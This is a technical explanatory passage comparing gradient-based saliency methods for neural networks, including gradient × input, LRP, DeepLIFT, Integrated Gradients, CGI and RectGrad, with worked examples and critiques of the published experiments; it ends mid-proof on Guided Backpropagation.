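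Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP is, in effect, gradient × input with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, the same as its slope. The two methods therefore give the same attributions if every nonlinearity is a ReLU, every layer uses the ε rule, ε is small enough to ignore, and the denominators include the biases.

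The rule's scores equal gradient × input even if the network has biases, although Sarpong and Commey say it must have none. With the bias of −1 on the first unit, that unit's relevance is 2. The rule gives x₁ 2/1 of this relevance, or 4, and gives the bias the remaining −2, which no feature receives. The scores are again (2, −0.5). If the denominators left the bias out, x₁ would get 2 from this unit instead of 4, and the scores would be (0, −0.5). These sum to the logit of −0.5, but they no longer equal gradient × input.

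DeepLIFT requires more. Its Rescale rule replaces each slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from their values on a reference input:

[f(z) − f(z₀)] / (z − z₀)

If the reference input is zero and the network has no biases, then z₀ is 0 at every unit. For a ReLU, the expression then reduces to f(z)/z, and DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and gradient × input all give the same map. The maps can differ when the network has biases. In the example, the first unit has z₀ = −1 and z = 1, so its output rises from 0 to 1 while its input rises by 2. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half the signal, whereas the gradient passes back all of it, and DeepLIFT's scores are (0, −0.5).

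Because of these equivalences, three methods with different names can produce the same heatmap on a ReLU network without biases. Their agreement is not evidence that the heatmap is right.

### Zero as a hidden reference

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes zero the reference point. The score estimates how the output would change if a feature went from its current value to zero, so a feature that is already zero scores zero, however large its gradient. If an image file stores black as 0 and the network takes those values directly, black pixels always score zero. If Birchfield had painted a black square in the corner of the automobile pictures instead of a white one, gradient × input would have given the square's pixels scores of zero even if the classifier had relied on them completely.

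Which pixels always score zero depends on how the images are scaled. Ancona and colleagues scaled their inputs from −1 to 1, so mid-grey pixels always scored zero. A one-pixel model shows how arbitrary this is. Its logit is 2x, where x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. On the −1 to 1 scale, the same brightness is u = 2x − 1, and the same logit is u + 1.

| Pixel | Logit | Score using x | Score using u |
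|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two models make identical predictions for every pixel, but their maps differ. On the second scale, the explanation is relative to grey, and black counts as evidence against the class.

Zero has some advantages as a reference input. Ancona and colleagues point out that if a network has no biases and its nonlinearities pass through the origin, it outputs exactly zero for an all-zero input, and that the output is often close to zero even with biases. Zero is also a natural reference for DNA sequences, which Shrikumar and colleagues encoded with four numbers per position, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Gradient × input then keeps only the gradient for the letter present. For photographs, though, any reference has the same drawback as zero in occlusion, because some pixels may really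 be that colour.

### Saturation, and averaging along a path

Multiplying by the input doesn't help where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with what amounts to a one-input version of the earlier DeepLIFT example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the output has saturated and the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0, even though x accounts for the whole output.

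Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, measures the slope along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages it, and then multiplies by the distance covered:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), even if the network has biases. For a real network, they approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, so the method needs that many backward passes instead of one.

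In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference reduces to gradient × input. Shrinking the input toward zero leaves every active unit active, so the gradient is the same at every point on the path. With the bias of −1, the first unit is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. The average gradient is (0, −0.5), while the gradient at the end of the path is (1, −0.5).

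| Method, with zero as the reference | Scores without biases | Scores with a bias of −1 on unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| ε-LRP, biases in the denominators | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| **Logit** | **1.5** | **−0.5** |

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth measured how much biases matter in real image classifiers. They trained three networks, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then compared gradient × input with a numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

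| Network | Difference between the maps, with biases | Without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG-16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56 | 91.12 |

The two methods gave very different maps for networks with biases, but the same maps, up to approximation error, for networks without them. The networks without biases were only slightly less accurate, so anyone who can choose the network can get Integrated Gradients with one backward pass. Most people have to explain a network that already has biases, so the exact proof doesn't help them much.

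Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA to recognize sequences that contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, while gradient × input missed GATA. The researchers attributed DeepLIFT's advantage to the network's nonzero biases.

Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the input equals the reference. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore still score zero. If the reference is another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

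Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because only x₁ limits the output along the path. A method from economics, which adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, attributes half to each. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

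### Why the maps look like the image

The product often looks better than the gradient alone, but Ancona and colleagues noted that it was unclear how much of the sharpness came from the image itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this without a network. In place of gradients, they used two vectors of random numbers and multiplied each by the same image. The two products looked alike, and both still showed the image.

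The effect is strongest for images that are mostly zero, such as white handwritten digits on a black background. Multiplying a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0 by the random numbers 0.4, −1.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.9 gives 0, 0, 0.7, −0.3 and 0. Other random numbers would also leave the background blank and mark the two stroke pixels, so the digit appears in the map whatever the network has learned. If black is −1 and white is 1, this no longer happens, because every pixel has a magnitude of 1 and the size of each score is the size of the gradient.

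Seeing a bird in a gradient × input map is not enough to conclude that the network used the bird. The bird's shape comes from the input photograph, which *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) describes as independent of the model's parameters. Adebayo and colleagues found the same outlines in maps from networks with randomized weights, although the signs of the scores had changed.

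Many heatmaps show absolute values, which hides this information about sign. Gupta and Arora computed maps of a handwritten 3 for several labels. The 3 was clearly visible in all of them, but the signs differed. The maps for "7" and "5" were each positive at pixels that belong to the labeled digit and negative at pixels that don't.

The usual colour scaling also hides the sum of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1 and acknowledged that a viewer usually can't see the sum from such a picture. For this reason, *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of their work, prints the sum under each Integrated Gradients map. The sum approximates how much higher the image's logit is than a black image's.

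### Making the classes compete

If the outline of the 3 appears in the map for every label, comparing the maps should help to remove it. Gupta and Arora's method, Competitive Gradient ⊙ Input (CGI), computes gradient × input for every class and keeps a score only if the chosen class "wins" that feature. Let s be the chosen class's score for a feature:

- If s is positive, keep it only if no other class has a higher score there.
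- If s is negative, keep it only if no other class has a lower score there.
- Otherwise, set it to 0.

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard signals inside the network, but this rule filters the finished map. It requires a gradient for every class, or 1,000 gradients for an ImageNet classifier. The following example explains the prediction "cat" for a four-pixel image.

| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Car | CGI map for "cat" |
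|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **4** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The second pixel supports "cat", but it supports "dog" more, so the method drops it. Gupta and Arora treat each score as a vote. Completeness makes the votes comparable across classes, since each class's votes add up to its logit. Their networks had biases, so the sums were not exact. For one randomly selected image on VGG-19, they found that the sum rose roughly linearly with the logit, but they had no theory to explain this. The result is weaker support for comparing votes than it may seem. Hesse and colleagues found that the individual scores were far from those of Integrated Gradients, and a sum can track the logit even when that is true.

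Multiplying by the input changes the size of the surviving scores but not their locations. All classes' scores for a pixel contain the same factor xⱼ, so whether xⱼ is positive or negative, the chosen class wins the pixel exactly when its gradient there is either positive and the highest or negative and the lowest.

Gupta and Arora reason that in a network with random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so a pixel goes blank with probability 1 − 1/k. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, which roughly doubles the share of pixels kept, to about 2/k. This share is a fifth with ten classes and 0.2 percent with 1,000, so the map should be nearly empty when there are many classes.

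They also need to explain why a trained network's map doesn't empty too. In a trained network, the gradient and the input are correlated because their product must sum to roughly the logit. On real data they put the correlation at 0.1 to 0.2 for the predicted class, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated random vectors with 10,000 entries. They then simulated competition between two classes whose gradients overlap on half the features. A constant fraction of the predicted class's total survived, both on the shared features and on the others.

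That model has only two classes. Gupta and Arora add that if each class concentrates its scores on 20 percent of the pixels, any two classes will compete on just 4 percent. With 999 other classes, however, at least one would concentrate its scores on almost any given pixel. An ImageNet classifier distinguishes many similar breeds of dog, and a feature common to all of them could disappear from the map because another breed scored slightly higher on it, even if that feature ruled out everything that isn't a dog.

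The rule's result can also change when every class's score shifts by the same amount, which has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a pixel's scores are 2 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "cat" wins the pixel. If the pixel contributed 5 less to every class, the scores would be −3, −6 and −8, and "cat" would lose it, although softmax would return the same probabilities. Subtracting the average over all classes from the final layer's weights, a remedy Shrikumar and colleagues had already described for a related problem, would make the two cases identical.

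Gupta and Arora tested the method on pictures of a bird, using VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. When they randomized any single layer, the CGI map became almost blank, while the gradient × input map still showed the bird. When they randomized layers one after another from the top, the CGI map was almost blank after the first step. Competition among LRP maps on VGG-16 removed much but not all of the bird. Gupta and Arora also trained a version of AlexNet on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until it was more than 98 percent accurate on them. A 3 was still visible in its gradient × input map but not in its CGI map.

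They judged all of this by eye from a handful of pictures, without a similarity measure. The 2/k calculation also predicts near-blank maps for random networks from the rule alone. On the trained VGG-19, they judged the maps, again by eye, to be about as good as those from gradient × input. They didn't test whether removing the surviving pixels would hurt the prediction more than removing others.

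## How does thresholding remove irrelevant features?

The gradient map of a photograph is usually noisy. Neighbouring pixels often have very different values, and many of the bright pixels fall on the background instead of the object. RectGrad removes most of this noise by blocking the backward signal, in every layer, at units that contribute too little to the score. Whether this makes the map more accurate or only easier to look at depends partly on where the noise comes from.

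### Four explanations of the noise

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) discuss three earlier explanations for the noise and propose their own, which led them to RectGrad.

The simplest explanation for the noise is that the network may really rely on scattered pixels, and the map may look odd only because people recognize objects differently. If so, a cleaner map would describe the network less accurately. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, do not rule this out, since a network might reach an accurate prediction from a few pixels.

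The noise could also come from jumps in the gradient at the borders between a network's linear pieces, such as the jump from (1, −0.5) to (−2, 2.5) in the four-unit network. A large network has many such borders, so two photographs that look identical can have quite different gradient maps. SmoothGrad, a method based on this explanation, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. If the input is on the four-unit network's border and half of the copies fall on each side, the average is (−0.5, 1). The averaged maps look smoother, but Sarpong and Commey point out that adding more noise makes the maps more stable but less local. Averaging would also blur any fine detail that the network used, so smoother maps don't prove that the lost detail was meaningless.

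The third candidate is saturation, which can leave an important feature with a gradient near zero. This explains the dark parts of the object but not the bright background. Saturation could still make the background more noticeable, because software usually scales a heatmap to its largest values, so noise looks brighter when the object's signal is weak.

Kim and colleagues propose instead that irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if at least one path from it to the logit consists entirely of active units. An edge-detecting filter activates at the edge of a cloud as well as the edge of a wing, so the gradient flows back to both.

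These explanations can all be partly true, and the question is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses averaging to reduce the noise in its maps, but says it is uncertain whether that noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method.

### Do irrelevant features get through?

To test whether a gradient map can highlight irrelevant features, Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for one trained on the original images. The patch held no information about the class, yet the gradient there was clearly not zero, even in the inner 8 × 8 square, where the first layer's 3 × 3 filters cover only the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient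 maps can be misleading, though they add that not all noise has to come from irrelevant features.

The conclusion depends on what the map is supposed to measure. In the version of the experiment that Kim and colleagues later quantified, every image had the same patch. Because the patch never varied, it could not help the network tell classes apart, but training also gave the network little reason to become insensitive to changes in it. Altering the patch might well change the logit. If it did, the gradient would be correct as a measure of sensitivity and misleading only as a measure of relevance. Changing the patch and recording the trained network's logits would test this, but they don't report doing so.

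In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) offer a more specific reason for gradients in irrelevant places. They built images from a top and a bottom block. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern of lines. The digit was equally likely to be in either block. Their networks were 99.99 percent accurate, and setting the pattern to zero changed almost none of the predictions, but the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

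When the digit was always at the top, the maps highlighted the digit and mostly ignored the pattern. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where a gradient map marks places where useful features appear in other images. They also proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the informative signal can appear in any block in the first half of the input but never in the second half. They proved that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally strong on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. Its gradient therefore doesn't show which first-half block contains the signal in a given input.

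Feature leakage doesn't explain the corner patch, because the corner never contained anything useful in the training images. The two experiments also seem to conflict, since a fixed, useless region kept its gradient in one and mostly lost it in the other. The images, networks and training all differed between them, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and marked which parts were object and which were background. They then blocked hidden activations in one of the two regions, a few at a time and in random order. After each step, they measured how far the correct class's logit exceeded the highest of the other nine, and they averaged the results over 50 random orders. Blocking object activations reduced this margin more than blocking background activations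 did.

So the background mattered less to the decision, as most people would expect. The hypothesis also requires background features to pass through the ReLUs about as readily as object features. As evidence, Kim and colleagues looked at the activations for several images with noisy maps and saw no significant difference between background and object regions. Counting how often units are active in each region would test their explanation most directly, but they left that to future work.

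### The RectGrad rule

RectGrad measures a unit's relevance by its importance score, a · R, its activation multiplied by its backward signal. The rule at each ReLU is:

T = 1[a · R > τ] · R

Here τ is a threshold chosen separately for each layer. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record every activation.
2. Start the backward pass with the number 1 at the chosen logit.
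3. At each ReLU layer, calculate a · R for every unit.
4. Set τ to the qth percentile of these scores, where q is a number from 0 to 100 chosen by the user.
5. Pass R unchanged through units whose score exceeds τ, and replace it with 0 at the others.
6. Send the remaining signal through weighted sums and pooling in the usual way, and repeat steps 3 to 5 at the next ReLU layer.
7. At the input, multiply each feature by the signal that reaches it, and set negative products to zero.

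The importance score determines whether a signal continues, but doesn't change its size. Kim and colleagues' published code calculates the percentile separately for each image, across all of a layer's filters and positions together.

The threshold is a percentile because a fixed value might block every signal in some layer and leave the map blank. By choosing the percentile q, the user largely decides how sparse the map will be. With q = 98, about 2 percent of the units in each layer pass their signals on, whether the prediction depends on a few strong features or on thousands of weak ones. A map with only a few bright spots is therefore not evidence that the network relied on only a few features.

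The table applies the rule to the four-unit network at the input (2, 1), with two fixed thresholds.

| Unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | a | R | Importance score | Signal if τ = 0 | Signal if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Signal at the input** | | | | | **(2, 0.5)** | **(2, 0)** |
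| **Times the input** | | | | | **(4, 0.5)** | **(4, 0)** |

Thresholding at zero changes nothing here because no product is negative. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the fourth unit's small contribution, and x₂ disappears from the map.

Gradient × input gave x₁ a score of 2. RectGrad gives it 4 because it drops the −2 that x₁ contributes through the second unit. That score is larger than the logit of 1.5, so RectGrad doesn't satisfy completeness. It also marks x₁ as strong support for the class, even though setting x₁ to zero raises the logit.

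### Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as special cases

Kim and colleagues prove that two older methods are forms of RectGrad if the final step of those methods also multiplies the map by the input and sets negative values to zero.

**With τ = 0, RectGrad is Guided Backpropagation × input.** A ReLU's activation is never negative, so there are only two cases:

- If a > 0, then a · R is positive exactly when R is positive.
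- If a = 0, then a · R = 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the rule blocks the signal.

The signal therefore passes only if a and R are both positive, which is Guided Backpropagation's rule. Both methods start with the same signal at the logit and treat it the same way at every layer, so the same signal reaches the input. In the four-unit network, this signal is (2, 0.5), the Guided Backpropagation map computed earlier.

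**Adding a small positive number ε to each activation turns this rule into DeconvNet × input.** The condition becomes (a + ε) · R > 0. Since a + ε is positive for every unit, it holds exactly when R is positive, which is DeconvNet's rule. The third unit in the example is inactive, but its score is now 3ε instead of 0, so its signal passes.

The DeconvNet result is weaker than the first. Adding ε removes the activation's influence on the decision, and that influence is the main difference between RectGrad's score and the backward signal alone. No τ in the original rule gives DeconvNet for every input.

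The ordinary gradient isn't a special case of the thresholding rule either. To reproduce it in the four-unit network, the rule would have to pass the second unit's signal, which has a score of −3, and block the third unit's, which has a score of 0. The rule passes only signals with scores above a threshold, so any threshold low enough to pass the second unit's signal would also pass the third's.

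### Which units count as important?

Kim and colleagues considered four quantities that a threshold could apply to, and compared them on a model with four units:

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b

The activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the units contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0 to the output. If the threshold keeps only one unit, that unit is different for each quantity.

| Quantity compared with τ | Unit selected | Its contribution |
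|---|---|---|
| Activation, a | 1 | 3 |
| Backward signal, R | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute value of a · R | 3 | −100 |
| a · R (RectGrad) | 2 | 20 |

The activation alone ignores how much the output depends on the unit, and the backward signal alone selects a unit that is switched off. This leaves the two versions of their product. Kim and colleagues agree that the third unit has by far the largest effect on the output, but they prefer the signed product because a classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, so they consider the units that raise the logit most to be the important ones.

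The network predicts the class with the highest logit, so a unit's effect on the prediction depends on how it changes the logits relative to each other. Suppose a unit lowers the "cat" logit by 3 and the "dog" logit by 10. This raises "cat" by 7 relative to "dog", which might decide the prediction, but a RectGrad map for "cat" omits the unit at any threshold of zero or more. If the map is instead for the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, the unit's contribution is positive.

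Dropping negative contributions also affects the layers below. Kim and colleagues argue by induction that if the rule finds the influential units in one layer, it can find them in the layer beneath. They approximate the logit using only the units the rule has kept. But a lower unit may support one of these and also strongly support a unit that the rule dropped for lowering the score. Its importance score then includes only the first effect, as happened with x₁ in the four-unit network. Like Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad also ignores the help an input gives by suppressing a unit that lowers the score. In the earlier chain of two ReLUs, x helps this way, but the unit it suppresses has a score of −2, so x again receives no attribution.

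As a check, Kim and colleagues tried a mixed rule that used the signed product in the last layer and the absolute product below it. The resulting maps often missed the object's distinctive features or highlighted the background, as in images of a carton and a soup bowl. This comparison shows which rule produces more convincing maps, but it doesn't establish which one describes the network better.

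Discarding negative values can help to locate an object, but a network may also use evidence that lies outside the object or counts against the class. *DEX-AR* (2026) kept only the positive gradients of the attention weights in models that process both images and text. Its score for how well the highlighted area overlapped the right region rose from 24.54 to 33.05 for LLaVA, by 2 points for Florence-2 and by 0.65 for PaliGemma. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studied images for which large negative contributions cancel large positive ones, and found that inhibition plays an important part in how the network computes its features. On such images, a map of positive contributions alone would leave out about half of the calculation.

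### Choosing the percentile

Kim and colleagues varied q on ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies, using the large classifier Inception v4. The maps were incomprehensible at q = 0 and became much clearer as q rose to 20. They hardly changed between 20 and 80, and became sparser above 80.

The rule produces poor maps at q = 0 because the threshold is then the lowest score in the layer, which is usually negative. Inactive units have a score of zero, so they exceed the threshold and pass their signals. In the four-unit network, τ is −3, the rule blocks only the second unit, and the signal at the input is (−1, 3.5), the same as DeconvNet's. The backward pass filters out almost nothing, and it is noisier than the ordinary gradient because it ignores which units were active.

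The long stretch without change probably comes from scores of zero, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In a layer of 100 units with 15 negative scores, 70 zeros and 15 positive scores, for example, every percentile from 16 to 85 is exactly zero. If the same is true of every layer, all of these settings give the same map, Guided Backpropagation × input. The rule starts to drop units that raise the score only when q exceeds 85.

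Measurements of other networks make this plausible. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) found that about half of the units in a small network were inactive on an average CIFAR-10 image. A plateau from 20 to 80 needs more zeros than that, at least 60 percent, but active units can also have a score of zero. For example, if a ReLU layer feeds into 2 × 2 max-pooling, only one unit in each patch of four receives any backward signal.

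So someone who sets q to 50 to remove the less important half of the evidence may remove none of the evidence in favour. Kim and colleagues used q = 98 for most of their pictures. With q between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass that might have helped to identify it. With q above 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The researchers suggest that these spots influenced the decision most, which is plausible for a butterfly, but they didn't test this by removing the spots.

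### Borders, pooling and dark pixels

RectGrad needed two adjustments to produce its best pictures. The first, the padding trick, addresses a problem at the edges of the image. Convolutional networks usually surround each array with zeros so that a filter can be centred on the outermost positions. If zero is an unusual value for that array, the units along the border can have very high activations and therefore high importance scores, so the backward signal flows through the border instead of the object. The padding trick sets the outermost ring of this signal to zero before it passes through each padded convolution. This could make real features near the edge too faint, although Kim and colleagues did not find that to be a serious problem.

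The second adjustment smooths the maps, which tend to look rough because each unit passes either its whole signal or nothing. At each max-pooling layer, the proportional redistribution rule divides the signal among a patch's units in proportion to their activations, instead of sending it all to the unit with the largest activation. If the activations are 2, 5, 1 and 3 and the signal is 11, the units receive 2, 5, 1 and 3. The three smaller units receive 6 of the 11 even though they had no effect on the pooling layer's output, so the smoother map shows less exactly what the network used.

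Neither adjustment addresses the final multiplication by the input, which hides pixels with values near zero, as in gradient × input. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, had seen this effect in maps for a model trained on faces. RectGrad gave cleaner results than Guided Backpropagation, but the lenses of dark glasses stayed dark in the map. When the researchers added squares to the pictures, blue squares showed up clearly, but only parts of the black squares' edges were visible.

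In 2020, Brocki and Chung traced this to RectGrad's multiplication by the pixel values. They put a black square on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect it, which it did with 99.8 percent accuracy. RectGrad gave every pixel in the square a score of zero, even though the square was the only relevant feature. Without the multiplication, RectGrad highlighted the square. In an ImageNet classifier with pixel values centred on zero, RectGrad suppressed mid-grey pixels, including much of the plumage of great grey owls.

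Leaving out the multiplication does little harm because the thresholds inside the network still remove irrelevant features, so the modified version seems the better default for photographs.

### Thresholding every layer or only the finished map

A simpler way to clean up a map is to compute it as usual and then erase its smallest values. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) does this with a gradient-based heatmap, setting a chosen percentage of the lowest values to zero before combining the heatmap with a second map. If this worked as well as RectGrad, there would be no need to alter the backward pass.

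Kim and colleagues argue that thresholding the finished map is too late. When they displayed the signal at successive layers of Inception v4, irrelevant regions had relatively small gradients near the output, but these grew as the signal moved toward the input. In the finished map, noise could be as bright as the object, so a final threshold couldn't separate them. RectGrad blocks the weak signals before they can build up. The researchers attribute the growth to repeated multiplication, but that alone would also amplify the signal from the object. To become as bright as the object, the background must grow proportionally more, perhaps because many weak signals add together.

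Weak signals can also add up to real evidence. Suppose feature p feeds ten units that each add 0.5 to the score, and feature q feeds one unit that adds 3.

| | Feature p | Feature q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5 | 3 |
| After a threshold of 4 on the finished map | 5 | 0 |
| After a threshold of 1 in the hidden layer | 0 | 3 |

Removing p would lower the score by 5, and removing q would lower it by only 3. Thresholding the hidden layer keeps q and discards p because the evidence for p is spread over ten units. Discarding those ten signals would be an improvement if they were noise, but the thresholding rule cannot distinguish noise from evidence spread over many units.

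The methods can also give the same feature opposite signs. In the four-unit network, gradient × input gives x₂ an attribution of −0.5. A threshold applied to the final attributions can keep or remove this value, but RectGrad with τ = 0 gives x₂ an attribution of +0.5.

To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues applied a 95th-percentile threshold to the finished maps of the other methods, which made them about as sparse as RectGrad maps with q = 98. By eye, the other maps still had more noise in the background. They then made three measurements on CIFAR-10:

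- **Corner patch.** They added up the absolute attribution inside the useless patch. RectGrad with proportional redistribution gave it the least. Plain RectGrad and DeepLIFT did similarly well, while the other methods gave it noticeably more.
- **Background.** For 100 images with hand-marked objects, they added up the absolute attribution outside the object. RectGrad had less than the other methods.
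- **Total variation.** This is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled map scores high and a smooth map scores low. RectGrad again scored lowest.

The three comparisons show that RectGrad removes a lot, and that a final threshold doesn't remove the same things. They don't show that RectGrad keeps what the network used, because a blank map would have scored best in all three. Kim and colleagues' retraining tests, in which RectGrad also scored best, address that question more directly.

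### Pruned networks and softer gates

Several later methods also select important units, but by different criteria. PruneGrad, which Khakzar and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks units by the absolute value of a · R, removes the lowest-ranked ones, and takes the ordinary gradient of the remaining network. If it keeps two units of the four-unit network, it keeps the first and second, whose a · R values are 4 and −3, and the gradient is (1, −1). RectGrad would keep the first and fourth, giving (2, 0.5) before multiplying by the input.

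PruneGrad also calculates all its scores before it removes anything, whereas RectGrad's scores in each layer depend on what it has already blocked in the layers above. Khakzar and colleagues removed about 70 percent of the units in a large ImageNet classifier, which changed the output by 15 percent on average. Above 80 percent, they started to lose units that contributed a lot. PruneGrad did better than RectGrad in their perturbation tests, and its maps changed more when they randomized the weights. This is some evidence against discarding negative contributions, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole improvement to using absolute values.

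Removing units can activate others that were inactive. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a pruning procedure designed to expose the problem. After the procedure cut a network to a tenth of its units, about 69 percent of the remaining units had been inactive on the original image. The pruned network preserved its response, but it relied on units that had played no part in the original prediction.

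Their own method therefore holds the unselected units at their original activations instead of setting them to zero, and lets the gradient flow only through the selected ones. Because every selected unit was already active, they could prove that the resulting model is linear in a small region around the input, so its gradient doesn't change there. They also rank units across the whole network rather than within each layer, so one layer can keep many units and another only a few, which RectGrad's percentiles don't allow.

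Recent work continues to look for small parts of a network that explain a prediction. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) selects subsets of hidden units that form paths to the decision, rather than using all the active ones. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses gradient × input to calculate how much relevance passes between words at different layers, then removes weak connections. Removing them after the full calculation cannot distort the remaining scores.

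One of its settings keeps a fixed share of each layer's total absolute relevance instead of a fixed number of connections. In the four-unit network, the absolute scores add up to 7.5, so a share of 90 percent would keep the first two units, which account for 7. If one unit supplied nearly all the total, the same setting would keep only that unit. This avoids a weakness of RectGrad's percentile, which keeps the same proportion of units however the evidence is distributed.

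Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, went in the opposite direction and made the ReLU's backward rule more permissive. They blame much of the noise on its all-or-nothing choice, which can remove part of a coherent feature because one unit happens to be just below zero. Their rule multiplies the signal by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the pre-activation:

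T = Φ(z/σ) · R

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If small changes to the input made z vary around its current value with a standard deviation of σ, Φ(z/σ) would be the probability that the unit is active. The forward pass doesn't change. With σ = 1, the third unit of the four-unit network, whose pre-activation is −1, passes 16 percent of its signal, and the first unit passes 98 percent. The map is about (0.48, −0.10), compared with (1, −0.5) for the ordinary gradient. The value for x₁ is lower because the map now reflects a unit that would switch on if x₁ were smaller.

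Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with their version in four explanation procedures, on three networks, and scored the results with five measures of accuracy, stability and localization. Their version scored better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. It lets through more of the signal than the gradient does, including negative signals, so letting too many features through can't be the only cause of noise. But they compared their version with the gradient, so the results don't show whether softening works better than thresholding.

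## Why are Guided Backpropagation maps sharp, and why do they barely depend on the class?

Nie and colleagues argue that Guided Backpropagation maps are sharp and depend little on the class because the backward rule partly reconstructs the input image, which is the same for every class. They prove this for an untrained network with random weights and extend it to trained networks with a less rigorous argument.

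### How random filters redraw an image

The network in the proof has a convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. (Nie and colleagues call this a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer.) At each position j in the image, every filter wᵢ covers a small patch of pixels, yⱼ. The unit for that filter and position has the activation max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ), where the dot product wᵢ · yⱼ multiplies matching entries and sums the results. The weight vᵢⱼ connects this unit to the logit of the chosen class. Every weight in the network is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

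As in the four-unit network, the backward signal at each hidden unit is its output weight. For the patch at position j, Guided Backpropagation therefore computes this sum and puts it back where the patch came from:

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢⱼ) · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

The proof works out what this sum looks like when there are many filters:

1. Output weights are positive and negative equally often, so their average is 0. The backward ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, which makes the average positive: E[max(0, v)] = c/√(2π), or about 0.4c.
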